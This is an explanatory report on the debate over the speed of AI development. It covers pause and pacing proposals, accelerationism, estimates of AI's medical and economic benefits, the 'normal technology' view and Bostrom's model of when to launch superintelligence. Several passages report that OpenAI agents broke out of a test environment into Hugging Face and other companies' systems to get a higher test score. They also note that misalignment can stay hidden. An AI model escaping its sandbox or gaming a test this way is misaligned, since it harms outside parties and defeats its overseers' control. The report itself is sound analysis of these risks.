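# How fast AI should advance, and what institutions a long transition would need

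## What is the argument about the speed of AI, and how did it begin?

For several years AI researchers, company heads, investors and campaigners have disagreed about how quickly developers should make artificial intelligence more capable. Some want to go faster because they expect AI to cure diseases and raise living standards, so they think each year of delay means lost lives and wealth. Others want to slow down because they think developers may soon build systems that nobody can control. Sceptics and academics used to lead the campaign for a slowdown. In 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, co-founders and chief scientists of the leading AI companies joined it.

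### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A system's *capabilities* are what it can do, as distinct from how safely it does it. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. People use these terms differently, so whether AGI has arrived can depend on the definition. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* notes, and "most" is a lower bar than "nearly all".

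*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Misalignment can be hard to spot, and it may stay hidden until the system has more autonomy or capability (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Many people on the cautious side think a misaligned superintelligence would pose an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

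*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats it as a matter of degree in an essay of 30 November 2026, quoted at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He put at one end the routine work that AI companies have given their models for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, with no human intervening or understanding. So one person can say that self-improvement has begun and another that it hasn't, and both can be right.

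A *pause* is a halt to some or all development of more capable AI, for a fixed or open-ended period. *Pacing* means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as a speed that society can adjust, going faster when its defences are in good order and slower when they aren't. He also separates pacing from safety rules. Someone could want strict safety standards and no speed limit, or a speed limit and little other regulation.

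### What would speed up or slow down?

"Accelerate" and "slow down" each cover at least four separate choices: how fast to build more capable models, when to release them, how quickly to spread existing ones through the economy, and how much safety research to do. Some people want to move faster on some of these than on others.

The best-known pause proposal, from 2023, covered only the training of the very largest models. It did not apply to other research or to products already on the market, as the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

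Release is a separate matter because a company can build a model, use it in-house and never sell it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was an internal research prototype that OpenAI told Nolan it never meant to release. Tighter rules on public release would not have affected that prototype. Amodei's November essay proposes restricting research use, but not sales, through a *waiting period* of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.

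Existing AI can even spread faster while the development of new models slows. Developers divide their *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, between research on new models and serving customers. Leicht mentions Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that Meta might shift more compute to customers, which would give people more access to AI but leave less compute for developing the next model.

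A company can expand its safety research without anyone agreeing to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz favoured such a shift, though he thought a forced slowdown premature. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he accepted that the shift might slightly slow progress in raw capabilities, and expected companies to sell more AI as a result of it.

### The range of positions

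Five positions cover most of the ground, here from fastest to slowest.

- *Accelerate.* The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds that technology should advance as fast as people can drive it. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," wrote Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.
- *Accelerate with safeguards.* OpenAI's statement of July 2026 fits here. The company said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help build the means, but proposed no slowdown yet.
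- *Pace.* Amodei wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities now, without stopping training or technical progress, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out.
- *Pause until safe.* Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause research and development on AI as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, for instance along the lines of their own scenario, AI 2040. They would resume, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race regardless.
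- *Ban.* The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, wants a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

People move between the positions on this list. By 2 December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) was describing OpenAI as another company that wants to pace, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The institute's ban, the last entry, is in one respect less drastic than Lifland's pause. The pause would halt AI research and development generally, while the ban applies to superintelligence and leaves developers free to build AI tools for medicine or energy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the call for the ban, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

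Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about facts. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks the necessary work will take many years. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. David Manheim, who took part in a 2023 debate about pausing, had a similar impression that the vast majority of that year's disagreements were about what would happen and few were about values. But the people in that debate already thought AI was dangerous, so his impression may not apply to Andreessen, whose manifesto is as much a statement of values as a forecast.

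### The 2023 letter and the accelerationists

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked every AI developer for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce.

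Nobody could measure the power of a model that did not exist yet, so the institute suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by a threshold on the computation used to train a model. As a precedent, it cited the biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and worked out rules for resuming them at the Asilomar conference of 1975. It also conceded that the reforms it wanted from governments would take longer than six months.

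The companies did not pause, and support for the letter turned out to be shallower than the signatures suggested. Later in 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose members worry a good deal about AI, hosted the debate that Manheim joined. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a long summary of it, records that the organisers could not find a single participant to defend the plain six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. Signatories had used it to back several different plans:

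- Some wanted to save the pause for the moment just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have better models to study.
- Manheim wanted to pause until governments had set up a regulator to screen frontier models.
- Rob Bensinger defended a total stop.
- Nora Belrose, on the other side, argued that any pause would backfire.

Amodei now thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

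The opposing movement had begun before the letter appeared. Its supporters call it *effective accelerationism*, or "e/acc", a play on effective altruism. Its earliest known trace is a newsletter published in May 2022 by four pseudonymous authors, the most prominent of whom *Forbes* later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Accelerationists generally consider the existential risk from AI negligible, and argue that if it were real, many AI systems competing in a free market would contain it better than a central regulator could. They call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

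The movement became widely visible during 2023, when well-known investors, including Andreessen, put "e/acc" in their social media profiles. In the manifesto he published on 16 October, he argued that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he wrote, so only technology can sustain growth. He also called it "a form of murder" when people die because the AI that would have saved them was prevented from existing. He did not estimate how many such deaths there might be or weigh them against any risk from AI.

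### From superintelligence to "Pacing the Frontier"

The institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. This time the signatories asked for a prohibition with no fixed length, to last until the two conditions in the list above, scientific consensus and public support, were met. They were an unusual political mix, unlike the signatories of the 2023 letter. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, mentions the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute soon reported almost 65,000 signatures, and its website later showed 134,015.

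The institute released a poll of Americans at the same time. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because a person can reject unregulated development and still want to win a regulated race. The 64% is the better guide, although it also comes from a campaigning organisation's own survey.

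In 2026, a series of disclosures by the AI companies themselves changed the argument. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Axios reports, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated means of pausing. It also disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July, OpenAI gave its account of the Hugging Face break-in, in which its own agents broke into at least two outside companies during a cybersecurity test to get a higher score.

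A week later, on 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that AI research might soon become automated enough for capabilities to advance faster than human understanding, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

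The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this was clever, because people could sign without agreeing that the time had come or on how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, thought the wording understated a serious chance of destroying civilisation. Both readings are fair. The petition is good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow AI down, but weak evidence of how many would use it. The signers were unusually senior but a small minority of staff. A rough count against LinkedIn headcounts puts them at about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI, and 2% at Google and its AI division, DeepMind.

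In September some of the leaders went further. Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because he thought both Anthropic and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%. Amodei's essay followed, citing the speed of recent progress and the Hugging Face incident. He proposed putting outside evaluators in each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies, and then with authoritarian governments.

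US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that "we can't pause" because China would not. China called the pacing campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Others doubted the companies' sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Amodei has since announced that Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model from November to January, chiefly to improve security and alignment, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

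### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and released GPT-6 Astra. The model's gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work led OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia to talk of the arrival of AGI. A stronger unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous questions in mathematics. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to in the near future. By his account, a few months at most usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Nobody has built superintelligence, and Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have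 a plan to align one.

### Two questions

The argument involves two questions. The first is how fast AI should advance, which requires weighing the lives and wealth that faster progress might bring against the chance of a catastrophe, and deciding whether to count people not yet born. The second is what people must build to manage the transition at any speed: ways to check on companies, a research culture in which people are honest about danger, agreements between rivals, and institutions that will last if the transition is long. The petitioners took up only the second question, but accelerationists have reason to care about it too. Leicht expects politicians to want to slow AI at some point whatever the industry thinks, and to use a crude method, such as shutting down a lab or two, if nobody has worked out a good one by then.

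## What would faster AI progress bring, and how soon?

The first argument for faster AI is that it could help cure diseases sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that he began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the best way to speed up medical research. In the essay's first part, he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People who want faster AI think every delay leads to more deaths like this. Andreessen says that AI can fix scores of common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

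A rough calculation shows why the argument has force. About ten million people die of cancer each year. If AI eventually prevented 95% of those deaths, which Amodei thinks possible, and each year's delay in AI delayed the cure by a year, then each year of delay would lead to about 9.5 million more deaths from cancer alone. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a model of life expectancy on similar reasoning.) The second assumption matters most, and it may be wrong, because something other than AI progress may determine when a cure arrives.

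Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces, and the rest goes to everyone else. If that held for AI, the public would lose far more from a delay than the AI companies would. But Nordhaus studied earlier technologies, none of which carried a serious risk of extinction. Economists have had to use separate models to account for that risk.

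Amodei has described a "dream scenario" for poor countries in which GDP grows by 20% a year, twice as fast as in East Asia's best decades, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person in five to ten years. He puts African income at about $2,000 a head, and China's is roughly $13,000. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. But Africa's population is growing by around 2.5% a year, which lowers the ten-year figure to about $9,700 a head, short of China's present income.

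### How a model could compress decades of biology

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the fullest account of how AI might produce cures so quickly. He imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which could work alone for days or weeks and direct laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers used to train it could then run millions of copies, each thinking and acting perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

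Amodei thinks the benefit of all those geniuses depends on whether intelligence is what a field lacks, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. He thinks biology often lacks it. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, the field could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

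He has three reasons for thinking so. First, the same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Second, many of the discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Third, many successful projects began as small, poorly funded afterthoughts. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, copies of a model could work on many of them at once. A tenfold increase in the rate of discovery would then fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10.

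Amodei doubts that anyone could fit a century of biology into one year. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, cells and animals take time to grow, and engineers need several attempts to get a new microscope right.

Amodei's reasons support the view that more intelligence would help, but they don't establish a factor of ten. Scientists who succeed once get better laboratories and students, so their later successes are partly due to resources. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many bacterial curiosities and couldn't tell which would prove useful, so CRISPR looks overdue only in hindsight. Amodei says he used no rigorous method to draw up his list of future cures. His cancer forecast is ambitious even by his own reckoning. He notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150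 years.

### The slowest step sets the limit

Suppose, in round numbers for illustration, that a new drug takes 12 years to reach patients: 3 years to design, 2 years of laboratory and animal tests, 6 years of human trials and 1 year of regulatory review. If AI makes design ten times faster, that stage shrinks to about 4 months and the total falls to 9.3 years. Even instant design would shorten the process by only a quarter, to 9 years, because the other stages would take as long as before.

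Amodei thinks trials of a good drug could also become much faster, taking about a year from start to finish. If that year replaces the 7 years of trials and review, the total drops to 3.3 years. Of the 8.7 years saved, 6 come from quicker trials and review and only 2.7 from quicker design. His timetable therefore depends heavily on how fast hospitals run trials and regulators review the results.

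Testing capacity also limits the number of new drugs. If AI produces 1,000 promising candidates a year and hospitals can test only 100, the other 900 wait. With more testing sites, hospitals could test more drugs each year, but the first new drug would arrive no sooner.

How far could each of the slow stages shrink?

*Laboratory experiments.* Growing a culture can take days or weeks, and animal experiments can take months. Better simulations might eventually replace some of this work, but researchers would first need good data to build them. Amodei says biology is short of clean data that isolate one effect from thousands of others, and cleverer analysis can only partly make up for noisy data.

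Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. He points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. But COVID was spreading fast, so the trials quickly gathered enough infections to compare the groups. Researchers testing a drug against Alzheimer's or ageing have to wait for a slow process to unfold, unless they find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the outcome.

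*Regulation.* Amodei thinks much of the bureaucracy around trials is unnecessary, and that mRNA vaccines could arguably have won approval in about two months. But some caution is justified. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

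*Capital.* Laboratories, trial sites and factories cost money, and so does the reorganisation that lets people use a new technology well. Weyl, Evans and White, in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, cite earlier economic research showing that technologies as wide-ranging as AI produce broad value only after heavy investment in skills, processes and organisation. They complain that spending to prepare institutions for AI is only a tiny fraction of spending to make it more capable. Investors have meanwhile bid up AI companies ahead of the returns. Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) attributes more than 15% of the gains in US shares in 2025 to Nvidia, but concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way".

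A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours, and the researchers estimated that it raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point. People use AI much more now, but the survey shows that many people can have access to it while using it for very little of their work.

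### What AI has delivered by late 2026

AI has advanced fastest where none of these delays apply. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day, much faster than any drug could be tested.

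In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven, mostly from a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best evidence on ordinary office work. They gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Human judges decided whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about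 twice the score of the next models in its table. That is a large improvement for thirteen months, but the model still failed on most of the projects, and a business that can't tell in advance which ones will fail has to check all of them.

Medicine has moved more slowly. One of the best-documented cases is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, which took about 18 months. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients. It also came about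 four years after the company settled on the molecule, so testing had already taken more than twice as long as design.

Studies of productivity find gains, though smaller than the models' abilities might suggest. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, with beginners gaining the most and the most experienced workers hardly at all. The assistant ran on a far weaker model than today's.

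Software is a better test of current models. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from struggling to write a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, agrees that many firms now have AI write nearly all of their code. But he says they ship software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear how much users have gained. Writing code is one stage of the work, and people still have to decide what to build and whether it is good enough to release.

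### What fast deployment has cost

The cost that economists have studied most closely is the loss of jobs for young people, and the studies of 2026 disagree about it.

At Stanford, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but total employment in those occupations has not discernibly dropped. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and young Canadians were finding fewer openings even in jobs that AI hardly affects.

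The studies disagree partly because the researchers counted different things. An employer who stops recruiting beginners but keeps everyone else reduces hiring at once and total employment only gradually, so the French figures are compatible with an early effect of AI. The Canadian finding is harder to reconcile with the others. It suggests that something besides AI, such as a weak economy, may explain part of the fall elsewhere too. A gap between exposed and unexposed jobs is better evidence of AI's effect than a general decline in youth hiring, but exposed jobs such as programming also differ from the rest in other ways. Together, the studies indicate that AI has probably done some harm to beginners in exposed jobs but has probably not caused mass unemployment so far.

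Speed also harms companies in ways that output figures may not show. Narayanan lists poorer code, software that is hard to maintain, and burnout among the programmers who maintain it. In research, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He worries that AI could make this worse, because people who consult the same few models will tend to have the same ideas.

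### AI as a "normal technology"

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor develop these observations into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

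They divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products. People and firms adopt the products, whose use gradually spreads and changes how organisations work. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the later stages are slower. Factories got little benefit from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings, retrain their workers and learn to manage production differently.

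Learning is also slower where mistakes can hurt people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but their development took more than two decades because nobody could let them crash thousands of times to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor expect learning to be slow in drug testing and economic policy too, since experiments there affect real people. In a World Bank talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He advised governments to build resilience and promote the spread of AI.

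On this view, the pace of frontier research has little direct effect on the benefits, because people benefit from a technology when they use it. Even if slowing the frontier would delay few benefits, Narayanan and Kapoor don't favour drastic restrictions. They think policies designed to control superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) contrast their position with "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck, citing Amodei's compressed century as an example. The label fits him badly, because he describes the same bottlenecks they do and rejects the idea that AI will transform the world in days. They disagree about how far AI can ease those bottlenecks. Amodei thinks it will increasingly find ways around them, for instance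 by inventing laboratory methods that make animal experiments unnecessary. Narayanan expects people to remain essential for the parts of a job that nobody can specify well enough to delegate.

The jump in the Remote Labor Index supports Amodei on one point. A firm may need years to reorganise around a tool, but it can hand a whole project to an AI with little reorganisation, much as it would to a freelancer. Software companies' experience supports Narayanan, since they have automated most of their coding and still haven't seen an explosion in output. AI research is the hardest case for him, because it needs few patients or factories and the companies doing it adopt their own models immediately. Narayanan thinks fully automated recursive self-improvement could upset the balance between human and machine control, and he would regulate it directly.

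A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the theory is popular because people would like it to be true. Readers can accept the theory's economic claims and reject the rest. Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI because thousands of organisations have to change before most people gain, but an attacker can use AI to write malicious software without anyone else adopting it. The theory's defenders accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that their argument for slow effects on jobs is separate from their argument about misuse, and that many readers find only the first persuasive.

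### Which benefits would a slower frontier delay?

When Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow it in science and medicine. Few people are, but a limit on frontier models would still affect scientists because they increasingly use the same general-purpose models as everyone else. How much they would lose depends on which benefits need better models than the ones they already have.

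Many of AI's benefits don't depend on faster progress at the frontier. Customer-support workers gained from a model that is now obsolete. Some of the gains Amodei hopes for in poor countries would come from delivering existing treatments, through better logistics and better-planned campaigns against disease. Present models can help with both, but these efforts mostly lack money, local staff and people's trust. He also imagines an AI that helps citizens claim every public service they are entitled to, which governments could start on now. Slower frontier progress would delay none of this, and might even help if developers moved compute to serving customers.

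Other benefits probably need stronger models. Nobody knows what causes Alzheimer's disease, and Amodei expects the answer to come from better measurement tools that do not exist yet. A treatment for ageing is further off. Amodei's predicted tenfold gain in discoveries assumes AI that can run a research programme from start to finish, but the models of December 2026 cannot yet build even their own successors without people.

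The set of tasks that need a stronger model is shrinking quickly. In October 2025 it would have included nearly all of the freelance projects, but a year later the best model could do two in five of them. A freeze in October 2025 would have given up more benefits than it appeared to, and the same may be true of a freeze now.

Even when a benefit depends on the frontier, a year's delay in AI progress may delay the benefit by less than a year. In the drug example, if hospitals are already testing as many candidates as they can, designing a new drug a year later doesn't affect patients until the queue runs out. If hospitals have spare capacity, the drug arrives a full year late. The figure of 9.5 million lives a year is therefore close to an upper limit for cancer, and the true number depends on how quickly the rest of medicine can put new ideas to use.

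That limit assumes progress resumes where it left off. wolajacy (2026) argues that it wouldn't in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. In this account, investment drives most of the recent progress and investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period of little funding or progress. Decades of cures might then be lost. The worry is reasonable for a complete halt, though nobody has tested it at anything like the present scale of investment. It applies much less to pacing, since training and sales would continue.

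## How much risk should people alive today accept to get superintelligence sooner?

Anyone who wants AI sooner because it could save lives has to weigh those lives against the chance that it kills everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to quantify this tradeoff in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that advanced AI could be an existential risk. He still thinks so, but now argues that people alive today could have good reason to accept even a large risk, and that in most cases they should wait no more than a few years for a safer launch.

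Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. Her chance of dying on any one day is small, but without surgery the disease will eventually kill her. The operation might kill her at once or give her many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which opponents of superintelligence often use, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. These deaths are part of the *background risk*, the risk of death or catastrophe that continues while people hold back advanced AI. The analogy also allows for delay, since a patient may do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

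In this paper, Bostrom judges choices only by their effects on people alive now, which is the *person-affecting view*. On the *impersonal view*, possible future people also count, so extinction would be far worse than the deaths of those alive at the time. Bostrom became known for impersonal arguments, but he leaves that analysis for later work. He also sets aside matters he calls "arcane", such as whether the world is a simulation.

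### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today, with a probability x that everyone dies at once, and never launching it. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life in the same two cases. If the yearly chance of dying stays constant, remaining life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so a yearly risk of 1 in 40 means 40 more years on average.

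Without a launch, a person can expect q₀/m₀ years, adjusted for quality. With a launch she can expect (1 − x)·q₁/m₁, because the longer life comes only if the launch succeeds. Launching is better when the second figure is larger, which rearranges to:

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

World life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average person has 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, people gain on average as long as the chance that the launch kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At that level, a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out at 42 years, slightly more than the 40 a person would have had anyway.

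If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so people can expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 67%.

These are break-even points for life expectancy. Bostrom told a reader that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be misleading, because the calculation leaves out people's dislike of gambles and the differences between those who would gain and those who would lose.

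### How long to wait for a safer launch

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose the risk today is 50%, so that launching now is worth 700 years on average, and researchers can cut the risk by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points, which is worth 70 years, and adds a year of ordinary life. A person also has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and losing the 700 years from launching, an average loss of 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. But if researchers can cut the risk by only a hundredth a year, waiting gains 8 years and still loses 17.5, so it is better to launch at once.

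The general rule follows from the same comparison. Write p for the current risk and k for the constant rate at which it falls. Waiting gains 1 + k·p/m₁ years of life for each year of delay and loses m₀·(1 − p)/m₁. At the best moment to launch the two are equal, and solving for p gives:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

If the risk is already below this level, the best choice is to launch now. Otherwise it is to wait until the risk gets there. Bostrom's appendix has the same rule written as a waiting time, t = (1/k)·ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)], where p₀ is the starting risk. For a starting risk of 50% and a possible life of 1,400 years, the rule gives these results:

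| Rate at which risk falls (k) | Launch when risk is at or below | Best wait | Share of people who die waiting | Average years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69% | none | none | 700 |
| 10% a year | 19% | 9.5 years | 21% | 899 |
| 100% a year | 2.4% | 3 years | 7% | 1,269 |

(A rate of 100% doesn't remove all the risk in a year. It applies continuously to whatever risk remains, so about 37% of the original risk is left after one year and 14% after two.)

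Very slow and very fast progress in safety both favour a short wait. When progress is slow, too many people die before the launch gets much safer, and when it is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. The longest waits come in between, or when the starting risk is so high that even slow progress is worth waiting for. Repeating the calculation every year would not put off the launch for ever, which was one reader's worry. The rule is to launch when the risk falls to a set level, rather than on a set date, and the risk keeps falling towards that level.

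A more serious problem is that the model overstates how many people would die during the wait. It assumes everyone has a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which means 2.5% of people die annually. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Most people have a low risk now and a high one in old age. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best wait in the 10% case would be nearly 21 years instead of 9.5. That figure is too high, because the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, but the right answer is still well above 9.5. In the 1% case, launching immediately would no longer be the best choice.

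### Impatience, a better life and a dislike of gambles

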